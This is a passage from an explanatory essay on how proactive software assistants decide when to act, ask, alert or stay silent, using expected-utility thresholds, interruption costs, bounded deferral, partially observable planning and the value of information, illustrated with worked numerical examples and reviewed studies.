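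LookOut then compares the probability with its two thresholds. In his patent on the method, Horvitz (2003), in *Decision-theoretic approach to harnessing text classification for guiding automated action*, uses 0.4 and 0.7 as an illustration, so that a message at 0.6 leads to a question. LookOut has three possible responses:

- Below the lower threshold, it does nothing. The user can still call it up by clicking an icon that is always on the screen.
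- Between the thresholds, it asks whether the user wants to see the calendar or make an appointment.
- Above the upper threshold, it goes ahead without asking.

If LookOut decides to act, or the user says yes when asked, it begins a second stage of analysis to find a date and time. It counts from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's mail means today. It also uses an approximate time for lunch. In the patent's example, Bob writes "How about lunch on Thursday?" and the system enters lunch with Bob at noon that day. LookOut opens the calendar, fills in the appointment and leaves the user to correct or save it.

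If the message doesn't indicate a particular day and time, LookOut shows the most relevant week or month. Horvitz argues that even an incorrect guess puts the user near the right place in the calendar. That makes a wanted but inaccurate action less harmful, so it is reasonable to act at a lower probability.

LookOut can ask its question in a dialog box or through an animated character that speaks and listens. The user can accept by saying "sure" or "do it", or refuse with "not now" or "go away", and the character then nods and disappears. If the user says nothing, the character waits, makes an apologetic gesture and withdraws. It waits longer if the user is more likely to want help or if it hears the user say "hmmm". Horvitz modelled this on a courteous butler who makes an occasional suggestion and gets out of the way when his employer is too busy to reply. LookOut also delays its offers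 to give the user time to read the message.

LookOut also had a manual mode, in which it acted only when the user clicked its icon. Users in this mode could have it display a red check mark whenever it would otherwise have stepped in, and could hover over the icon to see what it would have done. This partly addresses Shneiderman's worry about predictability, because users could check its decisions for a few weeks before relying on it.

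LookOut was a research prototype, and Horvitz's paper reports no controlled test of its benefit. The only user data in the paper are timings from several people, which he collected to decide how long LookOut should wait before making an offer. He doesn't report how often the classifier was right, how often people accepted its offers, or whether LookOut helped them schedule meetings faster. He argues that LookOut helps by saving the user steps. That is a good reason to expect correct guesses to help, but it doesn't show how much harm wrong guesses do.

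### Objections to the assumptions

The algebra is sound, but reducing the decision to one or two thresholds requires Horvitz to assume that the user either has one particular goal or doesn't. Everything else Anna might want falls under ¬G. If she doesn't want the appointment because she has already entered it, an unwanted draft is a small nuisance, worth perhaps 0.4, and p* is 0.46. If she doesn't want it because she is about to type an urgent reply that the draft would cover, the draft might be worth 0, and p* is 0.59. A 50% chance that she wants the appointment therefore justifies a draft in the first case but not in the second. The assistant can handle this by giving each possible goal its own probability and utilities, but then comparing one probability with a threshold is no longer enough to make the decision.

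Tang and colleagues point out that, for the same probability of a need, a system may be justified in stepping in or staying silent, depending on the quality of what it would offer and the risk of carrying it out. If Anna wants the appointment but the draft has the right day only 60% of the time, and a draft with the wrong day is worth 0.5 to her, u(A,G) falls from 1.0 to 0.8. Without the option of asking, the threshold then rises from 0.53 to 0.62, so the assistant that was 60% sure she wanted the appointment should hold back. Improving only a system's ability to detect needs would not account for this change.

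The calculation also treats each decision in isolation. It gives doing nothing a fixed utility, although an assistant that stays silent can usually speak a minute later. Tang and colleagues include that option in the value of silence, which makes silence more attractive than in Horvitz's equations when better evidence or a better moment is likely to come.

Hu and colleagues object that Horvitz developed his principles for occasional offers, such as help with scheduling when someone opens an e-mail, whereas their browser assistant, Ito, makes a decision after nearly every page the user visits. With fixed utilities, the twentieth interruption in an hour is treated as no more harmful than the first, which is hard to believe. Ito therefore places each new page in a group without asking and makes mistakes easy to correct. Twelve people tried it in a laboratory and rated it above the on-demand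 AI grouping in OpenAI's Atlas browser on 9 of 13 questions. Their ratings of control and predictability didn't differ significantly between the two, though such a small test could easily miss a moderate loss of control.

Horvitz's equations can account for this solution, but not for the accumulating burden. Suppose a wrong placement has a utility of 0.9, because the user can fix it with one drag, while asking still has utilities of 0.85 and 0.75. Asking is then never the best choice, because even a wrong placement has a higher utility than a question, and the assistant should act whenever p is above 0.125.

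Another difficulty is that people don't always answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe raise it in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011, first published in 2002). Their Electric Elves, a team of software agents, ran for more than six months in their research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings when its user was late, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. If an agent asked its user whether to postpone a meeting and then waited for the answer, it could keep everyone else waiting too. If it decided alone, it could make the wrong decision for the whole group. They report that a rigid choice between these two options failed dramatically.

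Suppose that Anna answers only half of the assistant's questions, and that an unanswered question is worth 0.25 when she wants the appointment, slightly less than silence. Then u(D,G) falls from 0.85 to 0.55, and the range of probabilities in which the assistant should ask shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.55. LookOut withdraws politely when the user ignores its question, which limits the annoyance, but the user still doesn't get the appointment.

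Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a planned sequence. Friday might first try to decide for itself, then postpone the meeting slightly to buy time, and only then ask its user. Postponing inconveniences the others, so the agent weighs that inconvenience against the harm of a bad decision. In their experiments, agents made more decisions alone when such rearrangements caused either very little or very great disruption, and fewer when the disruption was moderate. They report that the system made sensible decisions throughout its use, but this is their own assessment of a system they built.

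The utilities may be wrong. LookOut came with default values, which users could change, but a threshold that suits one task may be badly wrong for another. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise language-model agents that rely on "brittle confidence thresholds", which somebody has to tune for each task. Before each question, their method weighs the expected gain from asking against the burden on the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. This is evidence for recalculating the threshold as the stakes change, but testers have to fix the utilities in advance to measure success in utility points, while an assistant in someone's inbox has to guess them.

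Some limits shouldn't be expressed as utilities. In the table above, the assistant may send irreversible invitations once it is more than 97% sure that Anna wants them. If she has never allowed it to send mail in her name, being 99% sure shouldn't be enough. Tang and colleagues remove unauthorised actions from the list of options before comparing utilities, so that no expected benefit can outweigh a missing permission. The assistant can still ask for permission, but it may not assume it has permission because she accepted similar suggestions before. They also exclude any action whose chance of causing severe harm exceeds a set limit. Some users of the Electric Elves wanted to be sure that certain decisions would come to them, so Scerri and colleagues let users forbid or require particular actions regardless of the calculated utilities.

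Finally, all six utilities belong to one person. An and colleagues note that a shared assistant may be unsure because it doesn't know what somebody wants, because it can't tell who is present, or because it knows two people want incompatible things. If Anna wants a meeting in the shared calendar on Thursday at ten and Chloe doesn't, an assistant that averages their preferences might calculate a goal probability of 0.5 and ask whether to add it. But it already knows both answers, so it would learn nothing by asking. An and colleagues suggest that it should point out the disagreement, propose an easily reversed compromise or follow a rule the people involved have already agreed on.

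## The cost of interrupting and the value of waiting

Whether an assistant should speak now or later depends on two costs, and Horvitz's thresholds don't help it make this choice. The cost of interruption is the loss a person suffers because a message takes their attention at that moment, and the cost of delay is the loss from learning something later. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first published in 1999) shows how to weigh the two costs for alerts about new e-mail.

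### What an alert is worth

Suppose a message from Ben arrives while Anna is at her computer, and her assistant can announce it with a sound and a small window. The cost to her depends on what she is doing, which the assistant can't observe directly. It therefore averages over the possible states of her attention, F:

ECA = Σ C(A,F) × p(F|E)

The expected cost of alerting is ECA = Σ p(F|E) × C(A,F), summed over the user's possible states F, where C(A,F) is the cost of alert A when the user is in state F and p(F|E) is the probability of that state given the evidence E. If an alert costs Anna 1.0 when she is focused and 0.1 when she is idle, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she is focused and a 30% chance that she is idle, the expected cost is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. I made up these costs, which are inputs to the formula.

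Horvitz and colleagues listed a dozen states a person can be in, including focused writing, browsing, a meeting in the office, casual conversation and travel. Their Bayesian network estimates the current state from the person's calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, sounds in the office, and use of programs, keyboard and mouse.

Strictly defined, the cost of delay is how much better Anna could do by reading the message now than by reading it later. To calculate that for every message, the assistant would need to know her possible responses and their outcomes. Horvitz and colleagues simplify by sorting messages into a few classes of urgency and assuming that messages in each class lose value at a constant rate. If Ben's message has a 25% chance of being urgent (losing 0.05 a minute) and a 75% chance of being ordinary (losing 0.01 a minute), it loses 0.02 a minute on average, which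 they call its expected criticality.

Anna will eventually read the message even without an alert, so the alert's only benefit is the delay it avoids. If she would otherwise look at her mail in 40 minutes, an alert now saves 40 × 0.02 = 0.80. Subtracting the alert's expected cost gives a net value of 0.80 − 0.73 = +0.07. If she would look in 20 minutes, the net value is −0.33.

Urgency alone therefore doesn't justify an alert. A message that is certainly urgent is not worth announcing if Anna will look in ten minutes, because the alert saves only 0.50. An ordinary message is worth announcing if she won't look for three hours, because the alert saves 1.80.

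As time passes, the assistant has to revise its estimate of when Anna will next check her mail. Suppose she looked just before Ben's message came, and she returns after 10 minutes half the time and after 70 minutes the other half. When the message arrives, her next check is 40 minutes away on average. If she hasn't looked after 20 minutes, she must be on the longer interval, so her next check is 50 minutes away. An alert would now save 1.00, more than when the message arrived.

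Alerts can also change how often people check. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) had people turn off their e-mail notifications for a week. Some opened their e-mail program more often and others less often. An assistant that learns Anna's habits while sending her alerts may therefore misjudge how long she would take to look without them.

### Several messages in one alert

Several messages that are not worth an alert on their own may be worth one together, because Anna is interrupted only once. The net value of a combined alert is the sum of what it saves on each message, minus the cost of one longer alert. Suppose an alert for any one of three messages would save 0.30 and cost 0.73, for a net value of 0.30 − 0.73 = −0.43. If a summary of all three costs 0.85, because it takes longer to read, its net value is 0.90 − 0.85 = +0.05.

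The savings can be added together only if the messages are independent. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding them may overstate the value of a bundle, since messages that arrive in a row are often about the same thing. If Ben proposes Thursday, changes it to Friday and then cancels, only the last message matters. The summary then saves perhaps 0.30 and has a net value of −0.55.

### Priorities

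Horvitz and colleagues built a family of prototypes called Priorities, which estimated the expected criticality of each incoming e-mail. The clues included whether the message went to one person or a mailing list, the sender's position in the organisation, phrases such as "as soon as possible", verbs in the past or future tense, and direct requests. They trained a classifier on about 1,500 messages of high and low priority. One of the researchers then rated 200 of his own messages from three days on a scale from 1 to 100, and his ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the system's estimates.

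Many people at Microsoft tried an early version that sorted mail by criticality, played different sounds for different levels and could forward important messages to a user's mobile phone after a long enough absence from the office. Only a more advanced version, which Horvitz and colleagues used as a testbed, weighed criticality against the user's attention using the net-value formula. They were still working on ways to measure the cost of interruption. The correlation is good evidence that the classifier could rank one researcher's mail, but they report no test of whether people lost less time or missed fewer things with these alerts.

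### A positive net value is not enough

The +0.07 for Ben's message means that an alert now is better than no alert, but a later one may be better still. If the assistant knows that Anna will be idle in ten minutes, an alert then would still save 30 minutes of delay, worth 0.60, with an interruption cost of only 0.10. Its net value would be +0.50, so the assistant should wait.

The formula can account for this if the assistant instead compares the alert with a later one. Horvitz and colleagues mention that delay could be measured against a system that alerts people once the cost of interrupting them is close to zero. Compared with the alert in ten minutes, an alert now saves 0.20 in delay and 0.10 for the later interruption, but costs 0.73. Its net value is then −0.43, or 0.07 minus 0.50.

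Usually the assistant doesn't know when the person will be free. Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, proposed that it should hold a message until the person becomes free or a time limit runs out. To find the best limit, it compares the cost of waiting a little longer with the likely gain. It should go on waiting as long as

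f′(t) < λc

where f′(t) is the rate at which the message is losing value at time t, λ is the chance per minute that a busy person becomes free, and c is the interruption cost that waiting would avoid. If Anna has a 10% chance per minute of becoming free and c is 0.9, the right side is 0.09. Ben's message loses only 0.02 a minute, so the assistant should wait.

If both sides stay constant, a time limit doesn't help. The assistant should either alert Anna at once or wait until she is free, however long that takes. A limit makes sense for a message that loses value slowly at first and then quickly. Suppose Ben writes at nine that the ten o'clock meeting has moved to another building. The message's value falls by 0.005 a minute until 9:45, when Anna would have to leave, and by 0.2 a minute after that until ten. The assistant should wait for a free moment until 9:45 and then interrupt her if she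 is still busy.

Achlioptas and Horvitz assume that the assistant fixes its plan when the message arrives. They acknowledge that a better system would revise the plan as it updates its estimate of when the person will be free.

### Do people become free soon enough?

In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani analyzed the computer logs of 113 colleagues on three working days. The users had defined which programs and conversations made them busy. There were 4,803 busy spells, averaging 43 seconds, and most ended within one or two minutes. The researchers also replayed a week of e-mail for two people. If every message had triggered an alert, a wait of up to four minutes would have cut alerts during busy spells from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to 0 for the other. They later added adjustable time limits to Priorities, with a forecast of how many alerts each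 setting would produce.

The researchers treat the length of a busy spell as an upper limit on the wait, because messages can arrive partway through. But messages are more likely to arrive during long spells than short ones. With the reported mean of 43 seconds and standard deviation of 52, a message arriving at a random moment in a busy spell would wait about 53 seconds on average, which is still short. I am more doubtful about the definition of busy. If a busy spell ends whenever someone switches to another program, many of these people may have been counted as free while still thinking about the same task.

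*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) gives more direct evidence that short delays help. In its experiment, 41 people sat in the passenger seat of a simulated self-driving car, sometimes with a phone task to do. One version of the car's voice assistant commented on every event immediately. The other followed a fixed plan to speak immediately, speak 20 seconds later or stay silent.

When the assistant delayed its message, ratings of interruption on a seven-point scale fell from 4.02 to 2.56 for a later arrival time and from 4.34 to 2.51 for a blocked drop-off point. Ratings of usefulness didn't change significantly. When the assistant stayed silent, people also felt less interrupted, but they found it less useful. For a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, usefulness fell from 4.71 to 2.39. One participant was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely".

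Hamid and colleagues chose in advance which messages to delay, considering whether the information would still be useful later. The experiment therefore supports well-chosen delays but doesn't test whether an assistant can choose them. One odd result suggests that how much a message interrupts depends on what surrounds it. Both versions of the assistant announced an approaching emergency vehicle at the same moment in the same words, yet people found the announcement slightly more interrupting from the quieter one (2.46 against 1.90), perhaps because it stood out more.

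People also seem to receive suggestions better at natural breaks in a task. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study of 15 professional programmers, the programmers engaged with 52% of suggestions made at a break, such as after saving a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62% of those made mid-task, such as after declining an edit. Someone who has just declined an edit may not want another suggestion even at a break, so timing probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

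### How long LookOut waited

LookOut needed to wait only seconds, because its user was already reading the relevant message. Horvitz measured how long people spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. This time grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. In the sample he plots from one user, the times lie between 0 and 10 seconds. The curve may level off because people stop reading a long message once they have found the date, but he doesn't test that explanation.

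LookOut used a default curve based on these timings, but it could also learn a curve from its user or wait for a fixed time that the user chose. Horvitz describes two ways to apply such a curve. The assistant can make the utilities in the threshold calculation depend on time and message length, or it can calculate the thresholds as before and delay its offer until the user is likely to be ready.

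The timings come only from people who went on to use the calendar. They are good evidence of when someone who wants help is ready for it, but not of when an unwanted offer is least annoying.

### Silence as a move that keeps choices open

With bounded deferral, the assistant still plans for one message at a time. Tang and colleagues model the whole interaction as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the assistant can stay silent, ask, offer something or act. Each choice brings an immediate gain or loss and affects what happens next. The process is partially observable because the assistant can't see everything that matters, such as Anna's goals, how urgently she needs help and whether she can be interrupted.

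The assistant therefore works from a belief state, a probability for each possible hidden situation, and updates it in two stages. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that Anna is focused. It first accounts for how her state may have changed. If a focused person has a 90% chance of still being focused a minute later, and an idle person has a 20% chance of having become focused, the estimate becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. It then accounts for what it observes. Suppose Anna types nothing during that minute, which happens 20% of the time when she is focused and 80% of the time when she is idle. Bayes's rule reduces the estimate to about 0.36. By waiting a minute, the assistant has learned that the expected cost of interrupting her is about 0.42, down from 0.73.

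The total value of each choice combines its immediate result with the value of choosing as well as possible afterwards. For silence, this includes the chance to speak later. Tang and colleagues have the assistant speak only if another choice has a higher total value than silence.

In the example of Ben's message, suppose there is a 60% chance that Anna will be idle in ten minutes, and the assistant will be able to tell whether she is. If she is idle, an alert will have a net value of 0.50. If she is focused, it will have a net value of 0.60 − 1.00 = −0.40, so the assistant should leave her to find the message herself.

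| Plan | Expected net value |
|---|---|
| Never alert her | 0 |
| Alert her now | 0.07 |
| Alert her in ten minutes, whatever she is doing | 0.14 |
| Wait ten minutes, then alert her only if she is idle | 0.30 |

The difference between 0.14 and 0.30 comes from being able to change the plan after seeing what Anna is doing. Waiting is better than an immediate alert here if the chance of finding her idle is above 14%. In a group chat, another member may pass on the news first, which is another reason to wait.

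The model also accounts for the growing burden of repeated interruptions, which Horvitz's fixed utilities leave out. Tang and colleagues set a budget for total interruption over time. In practice this adds a penalty to every interruption, so the assistant should skip an alert with a small net value to leave room for a more important one.

### Discounting the future

Models of this kind usually multiply a gain or loss that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. *PASK* (2026), which describes an assistant with a long-term memory, states its objective in this form. The assistant should maximise the expected sum of

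γ^t × (value of help − λ × cost of interruption)

over all future steps, where λ is now the weight given to interruptions.

As Tang and colleagues point out, a discount factor means little without the length of a time step. At 0.99 per minute, the 0.30 that Anna's assistant expects from waiting ten minutes is worth 0.27 now, so the assistant should still wait. At 0.99 per second, it is worth less than 0.001, so the assistant should alert her at once. Ben's message already loses value with every minute of delay, so a low discount factor would penalise the same delay twice.

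An assistant that ignores the later effects of its messages will speak too often, because the benefits of a message tend to come at once and the annoyance builds up later. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in phone notifications at Twitter, where a system that considers only the immediate response will always choose to send. When the system also modelled each notification's effect on the user's later behaviour, it sent fewer notifications and people opened a larger share of them, while their activity on the platform stayed the same. But the system served Twitter's measure of success, and a person's activity on the platform is a poor measure of what a notification is worth to them.

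### Why systems rarely calculate the best policy

The best policy has to cover every possible belief state. With a fixed number of steps to go, the value of a belief is the highest of a set of straight lines (or flat surfaces, if there are more than two hidden states), as in the graph of acting, asking and doing nothing. According to *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015), the number of lines can grow doubly exponentially with time. With only two actions and two possible observations, there can be up to 2 lines one step from the end, 8 at two steps, 128 at three, 32,768 at four and more than 2 billion at five. Many of these lines are never the highest, and a program can discard them, but the problem is still intractable in the worst case. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) cites a 1999 proof by Madani, Condon and Hanks that no general method can find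 the best policy if the process has no fixed end.

Tang and colleagues therefore use the model as an "analytical language" and don't assume that existing systems solve it. Researchers who calculate with it work on small versions and accept approximate answers. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, modelled an assistant that advises a person on a series of decisions. The person is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always correct, but the person follows it only with a probability equal to their current engagement, which the assistant can't observe. Each piece of advice they didn't need cuts engagement by 30%, so three such pieces reduce it from 100% to 34%. If the advice saves them from a mistake, engagement rises.

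Steyvers and Mayer divided engagement into 20 levels and had the program search a limited number of steps ahead. In one simulated run of 100 decisions, the person was right 91% of the time with the resulting selective advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. In a wider set of simulations with the same settings, the figures were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%, so good timing improved on constant advice by only 3 points. If the person was right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, the best policy was to advise constantly.

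The model has an advantage over the alerting formulas because nobody has to put a number on the annoyance of unneeded advice. The harm from such advice appears later, when the person ignores advice they need. But the size of that harm still depends on the assumed 30%, and Steyvers and Mayer didn't test the model on people.

Larger systems usually make one quick choice at each step. Although *PASK* has a discounted objective, it has a language model read each new piece of text and output a single signal to stay silent, give quick help or start a fuller analysis. Staying silent means waiting for the next message, but the model doesn't calculate the value of waiting.

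*Proactive AI* (2026) suggests a simple way to keep later choices open without solving the full model. An assistant that wants to follow up in two hours should schedule a time to reconsider instead of writing the message now, and decide then whether to say anything. If a user preparing for a job interview writes that it has been cancelled, the assistant should think again instead of sending its prepared advice. The design also sets a deadline on silence, after which the assistant must send at least one message at the next permitted opportunity, whatever it expects the message to be worth. This prevents the assistant from waiting indefinitely, but it can also force an interruption when there is nothing useful to say.

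## What a question to the user is worth

An assistant that waits may learn more without bothering anyone, but only from whatever happens next. Asking can get it the exact fact it lacks, but takes some of the user's attention. In the example of Anna's appointment, asking had a fixed utility of 0.85 if she wanted the appointment and 0.75 if she didn't. Each number combines the value of her answer with the burden of the question.

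The value of information is how much the assistant can expect an answer to improve its decision, before subtracting the burden of asking. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in a 1961 book, and Dong and colleagues have built it into language-model agents.

### The calculation

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna wants the appointment. As before, a draft is worth 1.0 if she wants the appointment and 0.2 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0.3 if she does and 1.0 if she doesn't.

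1. Find the best expected utility now. Drafting has 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60 and doing nothing has 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.65, so the best is 0.65.
2. Find the best expected utility after each possible answer. If Anna always answers correctly, the assistant drafts after a yes and does nothing after a no, and both are worth 1.0.
3. Average these over the answers, weighted by how likely each is: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.0.
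4. Subtract the best expected utility now: 1.0 − 0.65 = 0.35.

In one line, the value of information is

VoI = Σ p(answer) × (best expected utility after that answer) − (best expected utility now)

The assistant should ask only if this exceeds the cost of asking.

The 0.35 is also the chance of a mistake multiplied by its size. Without an answer the assistant would do nothing, which has a 50% chance of being wrong and would then lower Anna's utility by 0.7. If the goal probability p is 0.05, the same mistake is a tenth as likely, and a perfect answer is worth 0.035. Above the action threshold of 0.53, the assistant would open the draft without asking, so an answer is worth 0.8 × (1 − p). The value peaks at about 0.37, at the threshold. A question that lowers Anna's utility by more than that is never worth asking, however unsure the assistant is.

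The fixed utilities now make sense. A perfect answer leads to an outcome worth 1.0 whether or not she wants the appointment, so 0.85 and 0.75 amount to a perfect answer minus a cost of 0.15 or 0.25. The question costs her more when she doesn't want the appointment, because then it interrupts her for nothing. The assistant doesn't know which cost applies, so it averages them:

| p | Best choice without asking | Value of a perfect answer | Expected cost of asking | Net value |
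|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Do nothing (0.965) | 0.035 | 0.245 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | Do nothing (0.65) | 0.35 | 0.20 | +0.15 |
| 0.6 | Draft (0.68) | 0.32 | 0.19 | +0.13 |
| 0.9 | Draft (0.92) | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

The net value is positive between 0.31 and 0.79, the same range Horvitz's method gave for asking. His fixed utilities therefore give the same range as the full calculation, as long as Anna always answers, always answers correctly and settles the matter with one reply.

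### Wrong and vague answers

Suppose Anna's answer is right only 80% of the time, perhaps because she replies before reading Ben's message properly. Starting from 0.5, a yes raises the goal probability to 0.8 and a no lowers it to 0.2. Drafting after a yes has an expected utility of 0.84, and doing nothing after a no has 0.86. The average is 0.85, so the answer is worth 0.20 instead of 0.35. Asking lowers utility by the same amount, 0.20, so the assistant gains nothing by it.

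At a goal probability of 0.9, the same answer is worth nothing, even if asking has no downside. A no would lower the probability only to 0.69, still above the threshold, so the assistant would open the draft whatever she replied. An assistant shouldn't ask if a no wouldn't change what it does, because asking and then overriding the answer would be infuriating.

Vague answers reduce a question's value in proportion to how often they occur. If Anna replies "up to you" half the time, regardless of what she wants, a question at 0.5 is worth 0.175, and she still has to read it.

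### Answers that change nothing

An answer is valuable only if it could change the action. In the example where the answer is 80% reliable, the goal probability moves to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chances, so on average it stays at 0.5. If the assistant opened the draft whichever reply it got, the expected value would be 0.84 after a yes and 0.36 after a no. These average 0.60, the same as drafting without asking.

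*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general proof. It also shows that, leaving aside the burden of asking, an answer can't lower an assistant's expected utility if the assistant updates its probabilities correctly and picks the best action from the same options with or without the answer.

Many systems instead choose questions by information gain, which measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty. Suppose Anna's assistant can't tell whether Ben wants to meet in his office or the canteen, and its drafts leave the place blank. Asking about the place would remove as much uncertainty as a yes-or-no answer can, but it wouldn't change the draft.

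Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared information gain with the value of information on ambiguous factual questions, changing only which one their system tried to maximise. At the most generous limits on message length, the version that maximised information gain asked 9.1 questions per conversation, and a language model scored its answers at 0.536 out of 1. The version that maximised the value of information asked far fewer questions, 5.6 per conversation, and scored slightly higher, at 0.553.

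### Questions that pay off only together

Suppose the assistant knows that Anna wants the appointment, but Ben's message could mean either of two days and either of two times, with all four combinations equally likely. The right draft is worth 1.0, a wrong one 0.2, and leaving the job to her 0.7. Drafting now has an expected utility of 0.40, so the assistant should leave the job to her.

If the assistant asks about the day, two possibilities remain and the value of drafting rises to 0.60, which is still below 0.7. Asking only about the day is therefore worth nothing, and the same is true of asking only about the time. With both answers, the assistant can make the right draft. If each question lowers the value by 0.1, asking both yields 0.8, which is better than staying silent. An assistant that looks only one question ahead would ask neither. Asking both in one message avoids the problem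 here, but sometimes the right second question depends on the first answer.

Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both look one question ahead, because planning whole conversations is too much to compute.

### Three ways to put it into an agent

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, add a choice that the calculation for Anna has so far left out, which is to look the answer up. Their agent uses probabilities but no utilities. The inputs to the three systems differ a good deal:

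| | Probabilities | Cost of asking | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | A language model restates them after each imagined answer | A fixed amount per question, chosen by the researchers | No live users |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | A language model scores five guesses at what the user meant | Words beyond a set limit per message | A language model, which nine people helped to check |
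| Li and colleagues | A language model samples possible goals and actions | None, only thresholds tuned on 240 labelled steps | A language model |

### Asking when the stakes differ

Dong and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In a version of 20 Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals and earned 1 point for a correct guess. In the medical task, it started from real chats between doctors and patients, had to pick one of 15 diseases, and earned 10 points for a correct diagnosis. In the flight task, it saw five rounds of a person's past choices and predicted which of three new flights that person would prefer. In the shopping task, the researchers deleted details such as size and colour from the requests.

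At each turn, the language model proposes several questions. For each question, it predicts the likely answers and re-estimates its probabilities given each answer. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has positive net value.

Two games show why stakes matter. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the agent stopped after eight questions about an animal, at only 55% confidence, and correctly guessed an alpaca. In a medical case, it was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. It kept asking because a correct diagnosis was worth 10 points, so removing the remaining 10% doubt was worth up to 1 point. By the thirteenth question it had correctly changed its diagnosis to constipation. A fixed 90% confidence threshold would have prolonged the animal game and ended the medical one after nine questions, with the wrong diagnosis.

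The overall results are more mixed. One score combines ten animal games and one diagnosis. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. But an agent that always asked 20 questions about the animal and ten about the disease scored 14.40. With a penalty of 0.05, the method scored 9.07, against 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions. On flights, it asked 1.5 questions and earned the same reward as an agent that always asked four. In the shopping task with the 0.05 penalty, it scored 0.52 and an agent that never asked scored 0.54.

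Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The exceptions they report came when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini, the method led by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, whereas never asking would have scored 0.

That last result suggests that the models' probabilities were faulty. If an agent's probabilities are correct and it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the burden of asking, it can't on average do worse than an agent that never asks. Dong and colleagues found that the models were reasonably calibrated about animals but less so about diseases. A method that asks too much when questions are burdensome is a poor fit for an assistant that interrupts busy people.

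The animal game shows a stranger form of the same problem. If 100 animals are equally likely, a yes-or-no question raises the chance of a right guess from 1% to 2%, so it is worth 0.01. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, an agent that correctly calculated the value of only the next question would guess immediately and almost always be wrong. The agent in the game kept asking because the language model's probabilities gave an early question a value of 0.26, when the model's stated confidence in its best guess was 5%. A single answer can't be worth nearly that much at that stage. The overestimate probably made up for not planning further ahead, which would explain why the method did well. There's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out when an assistant handles someone's email.

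### Asking the user or checking the records

Asking a person for something that the assistant could look up wastes their attention. In simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, Li and colleagues found 19,022 steps at which the agent lacked information. The information was in the records, the company's rules or the earlier conversation at 89.1% of these steps, and had to come from the customer at the other 10.9%. At 645 steps, the agent asked the customer for something it could have retrieved. GPT-5.5 labelled the steps and the researchers corrected the labels.

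One of their examples is a customer who wants to move to a "later" flight. Only the customer can explain what "later" means, but the agent can find the ticket number itself.

To decide whether to ask the customer or check the records, their agent samples five interpretations of the customer's goal and works out which next actions are plausible under each. It then uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, which is zero when one outcome is certain. Suppose "later" is equally likely to mean later that day or later that week, and each reading leaves only one possible search, a different one in each case. The combined probabilities have an entropy of about 0.69, but under either reading alone the entropy is zero. All the uncertainty comes from the customer's meaning, so the agent should ask. If the same two actions were equally likely under both readings, the entropy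 would still be 0.69 under either one, and the agent should check the records.

The agent asks the customer when its uncertainty about what they mean exceeds 0.25. Otherwise, it checks the records if its remaining uncertainty exceeds 0.20, and acts if not. A small language model words the question, having been trained to write questions that make the right goal or action easier to identify.

On 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, the agent succeeded 28.17% of the time on average, against 17.40% for the plain agent and 23.60% for the best earlier method. It also took fewer steps (21.3, against 28.9 and 23.5). Versions that could only ask the customer or only check the records reached 25.15% and 22.85%. The agent's lead over the best earlier method is about four shop tasks and three airline tasks, so it could be partly luck. Its gain over the plain agent is more convincing because it also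 appeared with stronger models. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, the success rate rose from 37.12% to 48.20%.

The rule doesn't account for stakes, so the agent needs the same certainty to look up a booking as to cancel one. The best thresholds also depend on the model. When Li and colleagues switched to GLM-4-32B, retuning the thresholds raised success from 33.26% to 37.00%.

We can use the value of information to make the choice if we treat a lookup as a question that reduces utility very little. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Anna wants the appointment added, a 25% chance that she has already entered it and a 25% chance that she doesn't want it for some other reason. Looking at her calendar reduces utility by 0.01 and shows whether the entry exists.

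| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.65 |
| Check the calendar, then draft if there is no entry | 0.79 |
| Ask Anna at once | 0.80 |
| Check the calendar, then ask Anna if there is no entry | 0.85 |

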